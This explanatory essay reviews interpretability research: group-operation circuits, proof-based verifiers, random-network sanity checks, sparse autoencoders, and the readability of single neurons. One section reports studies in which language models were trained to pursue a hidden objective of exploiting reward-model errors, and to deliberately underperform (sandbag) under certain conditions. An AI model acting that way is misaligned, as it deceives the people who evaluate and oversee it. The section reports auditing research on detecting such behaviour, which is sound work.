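A neuron can test whether the combined rearrangement belongs to this set by adding two numbers. Suppose the first number is 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4, depending on which of the five positions the first rearrangement puts card 1 in. The second number depends on which position the second rearrangement moves to position 5, and it uses the same values with opposite signs. If the first rearrangement puts card 1 in position 2 and the second moves position 2 to position 5, the neuron adds 2 and −2 to get 0. If the second moves a card from any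 other position to position 5, the total is not 0. There is one such test for each of the 25 combinations of card and position, and together the results identify any rearrangement.

The ReLU discards negative totals, so the network needs extra neurons with the signs reversed. Stander and colleagues therefore predicted that replacing the ReLU with an absolute value, which keeps both kinds of mismatch, would help. Accuracy stayed at 100% and the loss fell, which they say the matrix account doesn't predict. In other interventions, reversing the sign of one input's contribution reduced accuracy to 0%, while reversing both left it at 100%.

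They found no sign that the networks multiplied matrices, apart from the single-number representation. They also argued that most of the evidence for the matrix account fits the coset account equally well, because a neuron that is constant on the right sets automatically produces the patterns that Chughtai and colleagues had observed. The regularities that both groups saw were real, but they weren't enough to establish which algorithm the networks used.

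Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, then showed that Stander's interventions were only weak evidence for the coset account, although different results could have refuted it. They repeated the interventions on a network for which the account could not be true, and the results went in the same direction.

According to Wu and colleagues, both earlier groups had described individual neurons correctly but had not explained how they work together. The 4 × 4 matrices move five evenly spaced points in four-dimensional space into one another's positions, just as the rearrangements move five cards. Each neuron corresponds to a pair of these points, and a complete circuit adds up the contributions of all 25 pairs.

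This explained why the networks learned one of the card group's two representations with 4 × 4 matrices much more often than the other, which had puzzled Chughtai and colleagues. The one learned more often needs five points and therefore at least 25 neurons, while the other needs ten points and at least 100 neurons. The number of points also predicts which of the remaining representations the networks learn more often, whereas the size of the matrices doesn't.

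Theorists have since studied why representations appear during training. *Sequential Group Composition* (2026) finds that simplified two-layer networks learn a group's basic representations one at a time, in an order that depends on how the inputs are encoded. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) uses similar mathematics to study training on any finite group. This work supports part of Chughtai's account by explaining where the patterns come from. But the networks in *Sequential Group Composition* use a polynomial instead of a ReLU, so its results don't settle how the card networks combine their neurons.

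### Scoring an explanation by what it proves

Wu and colleagues tested the three accounts with a method from Jason Gross and colleagues' *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). The method assumes that anyone who understands a network should be able to prove something about its performance with less work than running it on every input.

The method uses a program called a verifier, which takes the network's weights and a proposed explanation and calculates a minimum for the network's accuracy. This minimum must hold even if the explanation is wrong. A verifier can always find the exact accuracy by trying every input, which for the card group means 14,400 pairs, but this requires no understanding of the network. A good explanation should therefore give a high minimum in less time.

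The verifier first builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly. Suppose the idealised network gives the correct answer a lead of 10 points for one pair of inputs. If the verifier can prove that the real network's lead differs by at most 4, the real network must also be right. If the difference could be as large as 12, the verifier can't count that pair, even if the real network gets it right.

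Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on the card group. The coset account gave a lower bound of 0% accuracy for every network. They also could get no useful guarantee from the matrix account, which treated the ReLU step as a black box. Their own account guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the networks. Computing the guarantee took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for trying every input.

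Across all 100 networks, however, their average guarantee was only 50.4%, because the guarantee was near 0% for about half of them. The researchers found that many of these networks didn't fit the explanation. Some had no neurons for certain pairs of points, and others combined the pairs inconsistently. Among the 55 networks with neither fault, the average guarantee was 91.7%. All 100 networks had the regularities that the two earlier groups had reported, so only the attempt at a proof showed that about half of them worked in some other way.

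A high guarantee is strong evidence for an explanation, but a low one is weak evidence against it. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the coset account contains real insights and that they may have been too pessimistic when they turned it into a verifier. Interventions have the opposite strengths and weaknesses, so the two kinds of test complement each other.

Gross and colleagues had developed the method on small transformers that pick the largest of several numbers. They found that shorter proofs required more understanding, and that more faithful explanations gave tighter guarantees. They also identified an obstacle to using the method on larger networks. An explanation leaves small errors unaccounted for at each step, and when a verifier has to assume the worst about all of them, they can add up until the guarantee is useless.

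### Stand-ins that fail on new data

Researchers often study a simplified copy of a network instead of the network itself. They might keep only the few directions in which its activations vary most, or replace each activation with the nearest of a few typical values. If the copy gives the same outputs, they may assume, perhaps wrongly, that the network works the same way.

Dan Friedman and colleagues tested this in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2024). They trained transformers on tasks such as matching nested brackets, built simplified copies of them, and compared the two on familiar data and on new kinds of input. The copies could match the transformers closely on familiar data but consistently matched them less closely on the new inputs.

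For example, suppose a network keeps an exact count of open brackets, and its training texts never have more than ten open at once. A copy that rounds the count to the nearest whole number from 0 to 10 behaves identically on all these texts. When a new text opens twelve brackets, the network predicts twelve closing brackets and the copy predicts ten. Someone who studied only the copy would conclude that the network can't count past ten.

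The two rules for the bit-reversal table likewise give different results at position 256. Wu's idealised networks are also simplified copies, but the verifier limits how far they can differ from the original on every possible input, which is feasible with 14,400 inputs. Nobody can list all the inputs to a language model, so researchers have to choose which new kinds of input to test.

### Hidden objectives planted in language models

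Researchers can train a large language model to behave in a particular way, so that the right answer is known, and then ask others to find the behaviour. Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic did this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Companies often train language models using a *reward model*, a second model that scores their answers. The researchers trained a model on invented research reports about errors that reward models supposedly make, such as overrating recipes that contain chocolate. Further training taught it to exploit these errors, even where this made its answers worse. It also exploited some errors that the reports described but the further training had not covered, which suggested that it had acquired a general aim and not just separate habits.

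Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what the objective was. Three could inspect its weights and training data, and all three found the objective, using sparse autoencoders, attempts to provoke revealing behaviour, and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only send the model messages and read its replies, and did not find the objective.

This shows that investigators can sometimes find a planted objective in a full-sized language model. It doesn't show how much reading the weights helped, because the successful teams also had the training data, which included the invented reports. Those reports resemble a designer's notes, and an objective that arose by accident might leave no similar documents. The comparison is also weak because only one team was in the restricted condition.

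The teams also had the advantage of good reason to expect that there was something to find. A team that expects this can keep looking after several failures and more readily dismiss an innocent explanation. The expectation doesn't guarantee success, as most people who tried Jane Street's language-model puzzle discovered. But a game in which every model has a hidden objective can't measure how often investigators would report one that isn't there.

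The rate of false alarms matters a lot when real cases are rare. Suppose a method detects 90% of tampered models but also raises an alarm for 30% of normal ones. If 10 models in 1,000 have been tampered with, it flags 9 of them along with 297 normal models, so only about 3% of its alarms are right. In a game with only tampered models, the same method would appear 90% accurate, and none of its alarms would be wrong.

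*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes a later game that included harmless models as controls. One team prepared five models, some of which deliberately performed below their ability under certain conditions. A second team tried to identify the underperforming models using the models' answers, internal activations and further training, but could not reliably tell them from the harmless ones.

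## Controls with nothing to find, and rival explanations that fit equally well

Researchers can measure how often an interpretability method gives false positives by applying it to a network that has learned nothing, usually a copy of a trained network's design with random weights. If the method finds meaningful structure in the random copy, the same result in the trained network is weak evidence that training produced the structure.

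How strongly a positive report supports a hidden structure depends on how often the method reports one in networks that have it and in networks that don't. If a method reports a "sentiment detector" in 90% of networks that have learned one but also in 85% of random networks, a positive report should barely raise our confidence that a network has one.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), by Julius Adebayo and colleagues, describes an early test of this kind. A *saliency map* highlights the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a network's decision. A network stores what it has learned in its weights, so a map that explains the decision should change when the weights do. Adebayo and colleagues replaced the weights with random ones, all at once or layer by layer, and compared the new maps with the originals. They also trained networks on random labels. According to *Is Task-Agnostic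 Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), only two of the methods fully passed. Many of the others produced a sensible-looking map for a handwritten 0 even when the network had trained on random labels and could only guess.

The choice of task can distort such a test. A picture of a single digit contains little to highlight besides the digit, so maps from trained and random networks may look alike for that reason alone. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures with several objects, only one of which determined the label. Maps from trained networks highlighted the right object and looked clearly different from maps from random networks. The paper still accepts the basic rule that an explanation should depend on the model it explains.

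### The dead salmon

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Using the standard analysis of the time, they found places in its brain whose activity seemed to track the emotions in the pictures. They had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. With 10,000 places and a 5% chance of a false positive at each, about 500 would look significant even in a brain with no activity.

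The paper reproduces the effect with a randomly initialised copy of BERT, an early language model. Some of the copy's activations correlated with whether a film review was positive. A standard correction for multiple comparisons removes such weak correlations. But a *probe*, a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property from a network's activations, also did better than guessing. No such correction removes that result, because a random network's activations still depend on the words in the review.

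The remedy is to compare the trained network with many random ones. If *k* out of *B* random networks score at least as well as the trained one, the *p*-value (roughly, how often chance alone would do this well) is

(1 + *k*) / (*B* + 1).

With 100 random networks, of which four do as well, it is 5/101, or just under 5%. The paper applies this test to three standard claims about what language models represent:

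- Sentiment: probes on every layer of trained BERT did much better than guessing, but no layer did significantly better than 100 random copies. The later layers showed an upward trend.
- Parts of speech: only the middle layers did significantly better than the random copies. Much of this information is already present in the *embeddings*, the lists of numbers that represent each word or piece of a word when it enters the network.
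- Geography: probes tried to predict the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia-160M, a small open model. The embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variation. After random layers the figure fell to about 38%. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and by the end the difference was about 25 times the random networks' spread.

The geography result shows that a control can confirm a claim as well as weaken it. The result also depends on what the researchers randomise. They kept the trained embeddings and replaced only the later layers, so the test measured what those layers add to the knowledge the embeddings had already gained from training.

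### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran the same kind of control on sparse autoencoders. They took trained Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights and compared each with several variants. In one, they replaced all the weights with random numbers that had the same average and spread as the originals. In another, they kept the trained embeddings and randomised everything else. A third was the model before training. As a control that should fail, they also fed the trained model fresh random noise in place of each word, so that a word's input was different each time it appeared.

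For each autoencoder, they sampled 100 features. A language model read text that activated a feature and wrote a description such as "the color black". A language model then had to use the description to tell correctly highlighted words from incorrectly highlighted ones. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1.

In the 6.9-billion-weight model, the average scores of the trained and random versions overlapped, while the noise control stayed near 0.5. Individual features that the researchers sampled show the same pattern:

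| Version of Pythia-6.9B | Scores of sampled features |
|---|---|
| Trained | 0.63 to 0.99 |
| Random, with trained embeddings | 0.62 to 0.97 |
| Noise in place of words | 0.39 to 0.57 |

The autoencoder also reproduced the activations with broadly similar accuracy for trained and random models. The gap in description scores was wider in the smallest models, which fits an earlier finding that such scores distinguish trained single-layer networks from random ones.

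#### What a random network passes on

One reply is that the autoencoders may be detecting real structure in the random networks. Suppose a word's embedding is the sum of two active features, *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂, where each *d* is a feature's direction and each *f* is its strength. Multiplying the embedding by a table of random weights *W* gives *f*₁(*Wd*₁) + *f*₂(*Wd*₂). The directions change, but the same two features are active with the same strengths. A random layer therefore preserves sparse structure in its input, at least until the non-linear step. Heap and colleagues found in small experiments that random networks with a non-linear step may even make their inputs look sparser. They leave open whether this effect or the preservation of existing structure matters more in full-sized models.

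On this view, when an autoencoder finds a feature in a random network that responds to the word "record", the feature is real, but it is wrong to infer that the network learned it. This also explains why the control may give different results for other kinds of data. Heap and colleagues cite a study of chess models in which autoencoders found much more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones. They suggest that rare concepts in language often coincide with particular words, whereas a useful chess concept such as a fork needn't be rare.

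Trained networks did differ from random ones in how widely a feature's activity spread over different words. Heap and colleagues measured this spread as *entropy*, which is near zero if a feature responds to a single word. Entropy stayed low in every layer of the random networks but rose in the later layers of the trained ones. The "record" feature, from layer 16 of a random network, had an entropy of 0.001. A feature in layer 20 of the trained network responded to parts of surnames, including those of Lena Dunham and Angelina Jolie, and had an entropy of 0.64.

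High entropy alone isn't enough to show learned abstraction, because features in the noise control also responded to many different words, with no pattern. The trained network differed in having features with both high entropy and a good description score, such as the surname feature, which scored 0.90. This is a promising sign of learned abstraction, although Heap and colleagues call the analysis preliminary and don't treat entropy as a direct measure of abstraction.

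### Random parts inside the autoencoder

A control can also randomise the tool instead of the network. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) left the language models Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B unchanged and prevented parts of the autoencoder from learning. An autoencoder has an *encoder*, which determines when each feature is active, and a *decoder*, which holds each feature's direction. In separate versions, the researchers fixed the directions at random values, kept them close to a random starting point, or fixed the encoder's weights at random values.

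They tested how much of the variation in activations each version could reproduce, and how well its single best feature could recognise a concept such as a news topic. They also tested editing. For example, they replaced some of the features for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo", so that the model should put Paris in Japan but still say that its people speak French. For one common autoencoder design on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, the results were:

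| Autoencoder | Variation reproduced | Recognition | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions kept near a random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Directions fixed at random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder weights fixed at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Features whose directions stayed near their random start also had descriptions almost as accurate as those for a fully trained autoencoder's features, with an average score of 0.88 against 0.90.

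Korznikov and colleagues conclude that these measures can't confirm that an autoencoder has found meaningful features. The recognition scores support this well. Guessing would score 0.5, and with 73,728 features in an autoencoder, some will match a concept by luck.

The editing scores are less damaging than they look. The score averages whether the intended fact changed and whether the other facts stayed the same, so an edit that did nothing would score about 0.5. Random directions scored 0.55, barely better than that.

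The version that matched full training wasn't very random either. Its directions had to keep a similarity of at least 0.8 to their starting points, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means at right angles. Such a direction can still have a similarity of 0.6 to something it has learned, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Raising the minimum to 0.95, which reduces that 0.6 to about 0.31, lowered the editing score to 0.68. That is still close to the fully trained score, so a small amount of learning has a large effect on this test.

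Across several designs, layers and models, the fully trained version did significantly better than the random version in all 30 comparisons of variation reproduced, 21 of 30 for recognition and 20 of 30 for editing. The measures can therefore often distinguish the versions, but the margins are small enough that a good score means little unless it is compared with the random version's score.

How well the autoencoders reproduced activations was the most reliable way to tell the random versions from the fully trained ones, but a test with known features shows that good reproduction doesn't guarantee that an autoencoder has found the true features. The researchers generated artificial activations from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time, and gave the autoencoders the correct number of features and the correct sparsity. When some features were much more common than others, as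 in real data, four leading designs reproduced about 71% of the variation. Three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, almost all of them common ones, while the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. TopK recovered 99.9% when all features were equally common. On the real language models, however, its random versions came about as close to the performance of fully trained ones as the other designs' random versions did.

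### Many circuits for one small network

A structure that passes every control may still not be the one the network uses. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) examines this problem in networks small enough to list the possible explanations. The main example is a network that computes XOR with two hidden layers of three neurons each.

The researchers first looked for circuits by running every possible part of the network alone and keeping the 85 that still computed XOR perfectly. For each circuit, they looked for all the ways to label its neurons with logical operations that fitted their activations. One reading might be "*a* or *b*, but not both", and another "*a* without *b*, or *b* without *a*". Each circuit allowed about 536 consistent sets of labels on average, for a total of 45,543 explanations.

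They then worked in the opposite direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for it in the network. The usual test is an *interchange intervention*. Suppose the algorithm calculates "*a* or *b*" and "*a* and *b*" separately, then returns 1 if only the first is true. For the inputs 1 and 0, it returns 1. If "*a* and *b*" is replaced with the value it has for the inputs 1 and 1, the algorithm should return 0. The researchers make the corresponding change to the neurons that supposedly hold this value and check whether the network's output changes in the same way. They tested just two candidate algorithms and found 159 ways to match neurons to steps that passed every such test, including at least one for each algorithm.

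As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit search and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm search. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match in the algorithm search, and none had exactly one labelled circuit.

These counts need some care because they include the same algorithm in different neurons and may count a circuit again with an unnecessary neuron added. XOR has only four input combinations, apart from the noise the researchers added, so there are few opportunities to rule out a label. The number of explanations fell as a network had to compute more functions at once, but only up to about four. A larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s still had 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers alone. Nobody has made such a complete count for a language model.

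#### When the simplest circuit is wrong

Choosing the smallest circuit can still leave rival explanations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives an example with two internal units, *A* and *B*, that both copy an input *X*. The output is 1 if either unit is 1, so each unit produces the right output when the other is switched off. The two smallest circuits are therefore *A* alone and *B* alone, and since the units are interchangeable, simplicity gives no reason to prefer either.

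Both explanations are also wrong. If someone sets *A* to 1 while *X* is 0, the network outputs 1, but the explanation that mentions only *B* predicts 0. Only the larger circuit, with both units, predicts the result of every intervention. Preferring a simpler explanation gives the wrong answer here, and an extra experiment corrects it.

### Matching any network to any algorithm

In the XOR experiments, each step of an algorithm corresponded to particular neurons. Researchers often allow a step to correspond to a combination of neurons instead, because a network may not store one concept per neuron. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if this combination can be as complicated as one likes. Their argument has four main premises:

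1. An algorithm calculates a series of values, and one can predict its output if any value is replaced by the one it would have had for another input.
2. A network implements the algorithm if some translation between its activations and the algorithm's values gives these replacements the same effect in both.
3. The translation has to be reversible and respect the order of the layers, but it doesn't have to be linear.
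4. Different inputs produce different activations in the hidden layers, and suitable activations there can produce any output.

Under these and similar conditions, they prove that a translation exists between any network and any algorithm. Roughly, this is because the hidden activations still contain everything about the input. A complicated enough translation can therefore do the algorithm's work itself, by working out what the input was, calculating whatever value the algorithm needs, and choosing activations that lead to the required output. The one-time pad, a cipher whose key is as long as the message, is similar. For any ciphertext and any message of the same length, some key turns one into the other.

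Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia models on sentences such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a book to", where the next word should be "Mary". With flexible translations, an algorithm for this task passed 100% of interchange interventions in randomly initialised models. It also matched the smallest trained models almost perfectly, even though those models can't do the task.

Restricting the translation to linear functions blocks this trick. But the result then depends on the assumption that networks store information linearly, and there is growing evidence that they don't always. Sutter and colleagues call this a dilemma, because researchers may miss a real algorithm if the limit is strict and will find algorithms that aren't there if it is loose. They see no principled way to balance a translation's complexity against its accuracy.

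Researchers could count the translation as part of the explanation's length, just as the program that reproduces the Russian S-box had to include all its constants. Putting the whole algorithm into the translation would then not make the explanation any shorter. Sutter and colleagues found that the complexity needed for a perfect match fell as training progressed, so measuring it tells researchers something that the match alone doesn't. It remains unclear how long a translation they should accept.

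### Whether several explanations can all be right

Some researchers, including Williams and colleagues, don't expect a unique explanation and would settle for one that lets people predict and control the system. Méloux and colleagues point out that physics has two formulations of mechanics, Lagrangian and Hamiltonian, that start from different quantities but predict identical results. The three decompositions of the Russian S-box are likewise all correct, because they give identical outputs.

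This reply works for explanations that predict the same results for anything someone might want to do to the system. The explanations "*A* alone" and "*B* alone" predict different results. An engineer who believed that *A* alone produced an unwanted behaviour would switch it off and find that the behaviour continued, because *B* also produces it. Researchers have observed this kind of compensation in language models, where other parts take over after an intervention.

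A related dispute concerns interventions on combinations of neurons. In 2023 Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues argued that these can activate normally dormant pathways, so that an edit succeeds even though the network doesn't ordinarily work that way. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) answered that Makelov's group had defined an illusion too broadly, since even intuitive and desirable explanations could meet the definition. They attributed the illusions seen in practice to the way Makelov's group had trained and evaluated the method. According to Méloux and colleagues, they also argued that the explanations remained useful for prediction and control. This argument supports using the method to change a model's behaviour, but provides less evidence of how the model works when nobody intervenes.

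*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also takes a pragmatic position, but asks researchers to report every explanation that the evidence does not rule out. After the first experiment on the network with two units, an honest researcher would report that either unit is sufficient. Someone who believes in a single true algorithm needs to report the remaining explanations too, because they can't claim to have found that algorithm until the evidence rules out the alternatives.

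### One neuron, two datasets

An explanation can also fail because of the examples that suggested it. Researchers often interpret a neuron by collecting the sentences that activate it most and looking for a common theme. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, did this for neurons in BERT's final layer and found that a seemingly consistent theme could be misleading, because the same neuron appeared to represent different things in different datasets.

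They trace this partly to the geometry of BERT's activations and partly to the data, since any collection of text covers only a narrow range of possible English sentences. A hypothetical neuron might respond to a mixture of short sentences, names and numbers. In sports news, the sentences that activated it most would be match results, and in an encyclopedia they would be dates of birth. Each theme would accurately describe the top sentences from its own source but miss the broader mixture the neuron responds to.

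Comparing the model with a randomly weighted one wouldn't expose this mistake, because the neuron's response may well come from training. Testing on a second dataset would expose it, so Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend using several datasets.

### What a sound test needs

Suppose researchers believe that a certain direction in a language model's activations represents whether a film review is positive. They should first choose a chance comparison that fits the claim. Randomising the whole network tests whether training matters, while randomising only the later layers tests whether those layers add anything to the embeddings. Shuffling the labels shows how well a probe can do by fitting noise. To check whether the direction itself is special, they can compare it with random directions, as researchers do in studies of single neurons. These controls often take little compute. Under the formula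 above, 20 random networks are enough for a *p*-value below 5%, provided none does as well as the trained one.

The researchers should then stop revising their description of the direction and use it to predict the direction's activity on text they did not use to find it. New film reviews are a weak test because they share the vocabulary of the old ones. Restaurant reviews, sarcastic reviews and neutral plot summaries that contain words like "terrible" would be more likely to expose a wrong description.

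Researchers who claim that the model uses the direction also have to change the activations along it and predict the effect on the output. They should intervene on parts that their explanation leaves out too, since that is how the second unit in the small example was found. A successful edit is stronger evidence if edits of the same size along random directions don't have the same effect.

Searching for rival explanations is the hardest part. Méloux and colleagues could list the alternatives only because their networks had a handful of neurons, and even then they had to skip the larger circuits in some experiments. In a language model, researchers can repeat the analysis with other random seeds, datasets and settings to see whether they get the same explanation. If they get two, they can look for an intervention for which the two predict different results. But in a large network, nobody knows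 in advance which interventions those will be, because a backup pathway may become active only in certain contexts.

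## Language models: are single neurons already readable?

Researchers began with neurons, the most obvious parts of a neural network to examine. In 2015 Andrej Karpathy and colleagues inspected individual neurons in recurrent networks, an earlier kind of language model. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, they found some that tracked quotation marks, brackets or the length of a line, although nobody had trained the networks to do so. If all neurons were this simple, an investigator could label each one and then trace the connections between them.

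Other neurons seemed to make no sense. The most famous, in the image-recognition network InceptionV1, responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Language models have similar neurons. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) shows one that responds to six unrelated sequences of words, as well as one that responds only to French text. Researchers call a neuron *monosemantic* if it has a single meaning and *polysemantic* if it has several unrelated ones.

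### From neurons to sparse autoencoders

The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons was superposition, the idea that a network's features overlap. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* gives an example of two neurons representing five concepts. Neuron A at 0.5 and neuron B at 0 together mean "dog", while A at 1 and B at 0.5 mean "apple". Neither neuron means anything alone. The scheme works as long as the network rarely has to represent two of the concepts at once, because "dog" and "heart" together might look like "apple". To see whether networks do this, researchers at Anthropic trained a very small one that had to represent 400 features with only 30 neurons.

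If language models work this way, the mixture in any one neuron is arbitrary. The network could have overlapped its features in many other ways that worked about as well, so knowing which concepts share a neuron reveals almost nothing. Researchers therefore kept the simplicity assumption but looked for simple parts in directions that involve many neurons. Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) concluded that the neuron isn't a natural unit for human understanding and used a sparse autoencoder to look for better units.

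By mid-2024 researchers had extracted features from models with billions of weights, but the features were an imperfect substitute for the network. Inserting an autoencoder at one layer gives later layers an approximation of the real activations. According to Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, even with one of the best autoencoders, the model then usually predicts text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. Tracing a circuit of such features requires autoencoders at several layers, which may worsen predictions further. Bushnaq thought people overlooked this because papers report loss on a linear scale, where a rise from 1.5 to 2.0 looks the same as one from 4.5 to 5.0 but is much worse. Leo Gao and Neel Nanda broadly agreed, but neither thought that accurate reconstruction was all that mattered.

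In a July 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, Nanda, who runs Google DeepMind's interpretability team, said that sparse autoencoders had been the field's biggest bet and hadn't lived up to expectations. He said simple probes often worked better. He no longer saw a path to understanding models deeply and reliably, though he still thought interpretability could be one useful safeguard among several. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that sparse autoencoders can also produce plausible explanations of randomly initialised networks.

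These disappointments mainly concern findability, since a model might contain simple features that autoencoders fail to recover.

### Cammarata's case for going back

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argued that the field had abandoned neurons because it misread the early evidence. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped develop methods for studying single neurons at OpenAI and had come to believe in superposition. He calls the essay informal and its thesis "a working hypothesis".

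Cammarata also reinterprets some of his own evidence. In 2019 he and Chris Olah found a circuit in InceptionV1 in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons. They concluded that the network was storing the car feature there for later neurons to recover, and this became the original example of superposition in a circuit. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination, and he knows of no second published circuit with the right structure. He has also changed his mind about the famous neuron for cats and cars, and now thinks it responds to a V shape that both have in common, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). This is easy to test, because a plain V with no cat or car should also activate the neuron.

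Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 at the same size and on the same data, but with later improvements that help deep layers learn. Researchers who first studied the network found almost no readable neurons in its last layer, and he now judges 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that neurons in the smaller networks covered broader concepts. A small network might have one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger one had separate neurons for specific cars. Superposition would lead us to expect more neurons that mix unrelated concepts in the smaller networks, because they have less room.

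This is good evidence that an image network can do its job without mixed neurons, but weaker evidence about the original InceptionV1, because the improved networks differ from it. Cammarata therefore also retrained the original design, whose deep layers were still messy, and followed its least readable neurons as they developed. These neurons seemed to grow into neighbouring concepts rather than unrelated ones.

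Cammarata calls this pattern *recursive generalization*. A neuron begins with one meaning and gains others, each building on an earlier one. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy" at all. Someone who saw only the finished neuron might call it an arbitrary mixture. Cammarata cares more about why things share a neuron than about how many do.

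People can connect almost any two ideas through enough intermediate steps. The training history helps, because it shows whether the steps occurred in the proposed order. For neurons in a trained model, researchers could estimate how often people see connections by chance by mixing up the texts that activate different neurons and asking judges, who don't know which sets are real, whether they see a connection in each set. If the judges found one in most of the shuffled sets, finding one for most real neurons would be weak evidence that the neurons are readable.

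#### The 90% estimate

In recent language models, a neuron's activation is the product of two numbers, a gate and a second value, and it can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive. Cammarata counts each sign, or *pole*, separately. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open Chinese model, he estimates that:

- roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots;
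- about 7% have two related jobs;
- about 2% to 4% are not yet understood.

By this count, a neuron that responded positively to cats and negatively to tax law would have two clean poles. Counting the poles separately is reasonable because the two signs have opposite effects on later layers, but it gives a higher figure than counting whole neurons would.

Cammarata warns that the numbers depend on where one sets the thresholds. One neuron responds most strongly to the Titanic, but its weaker activations include stories of other voyages, steam engines and other technologies of the period. It could be called a Titanic neuron if one counts only the strongest activations, but including the weaker ones would require a longer description. The result also depends on the layer and on what counts as one thing, such as whether closely related idioms in two languages should be counted together. Tools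 can also introduce errors. Some of the Titanic neuron's activations seemed unrelated because the tool examined only the preceding text and missed that the next word was "boat". Cammarata doesn't consider a single score very important, but early reviewers felt lost without one.

Earlier ratings were much lower. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, the median neuron in a small one-layer model scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability. An OpenAI project that Cammarata started in 2023 found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. But the models, tools and thresholds have all changed since then, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the improvement comes from the neurons themselves.

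*Sparse Transformer* (2026), published in the same month as the essay, reported a less favourable result. GPT-4o-mini described the contexts that most strongly activated a neuron, then used the description to predict which of 20 new examples would activate it. Across 100 neurons in a model designed to keep only a few neurons active at once, the average accuracy was 0.866. This was 43% better than for an ordinary model with the same loss, which implies that the ordinary neurons scored about 0.61, where guessing would score 0.5. Ordinary neurons evidently don't look clean by every standard measure, although a more capable model than GPT-4o-mini might have written better descriptions, and these were not the neurons Cammarata audited.

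#### What a label leaves out

Some researchers sharply criticized the essay, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand*. Chris Potts of Stanford University said it was little more than a hunch and left the basic difficulties as hard as before. Jacob Hilton of ARC estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings, and thought the essay gave the public an unrealistic picture of the field.

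Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% measure different things. One can know what activates a neuron without knowing how thousands of neurons together produce a proof or a lie. Each transistor in the MOS 6502 processor, for example, is a simple switch, but neuroscience methods still didn't explain how the chip runs Donkey Kong.

The small remainder could also matter. A model with a million neurons has two million poles, so 2% to 4% is 40,000 to 80,000 poles that nobody understands. Wiblin asked Nanda in 2025 whether deception could be in the last 10% or 1% of a model that researchers don't understand.

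### Tests on a large language model

Goodfire published *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a technical companion to the essay, on 10 November 2026. The paper studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a *mixture-of-experts* model. Each layer of such a model divides its neurons into groups called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few experts. In this model, the chosen experts in a layer together contain 4,096 neurons.

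For each token, the researchers kept the 320 strongest of these activations in every layer and set the other 92.2% to zero. The model's loss rose by just 2.9%. This supports the claim that only a small part of the model matters much for any one token. It doesn't show that people can read that part, since 320 activations would be just as sparse if they meant nothing to a person. Bushnaq's warning about loss applies here too. A small rise can represent a considerable drop in ability in a good model, and an average over many texts may hide a large effect on a few.

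To find out what the neurons do, Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier neurons activate each one and which later parts of the model use its output. They then grouped each neuron's activations into *modes* by the connections involved. One neuron, for example, has a main mode for Colorado and a rare one for tornadoes. Most neurons had either a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. The researchers acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, meaning they have more than one meaning.

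This bears on the identity claim more directly than a search for similar-looking texts, because it relies on connections the model uses. But the number of modes depends partly on how the connections are grouped. Tigges and colleagues therefore set up baselines from random directions, each of which mixes many neurons. If these random mixtures had equally few modes, the low number would reflect the grouping method rather than anything special about neurons.

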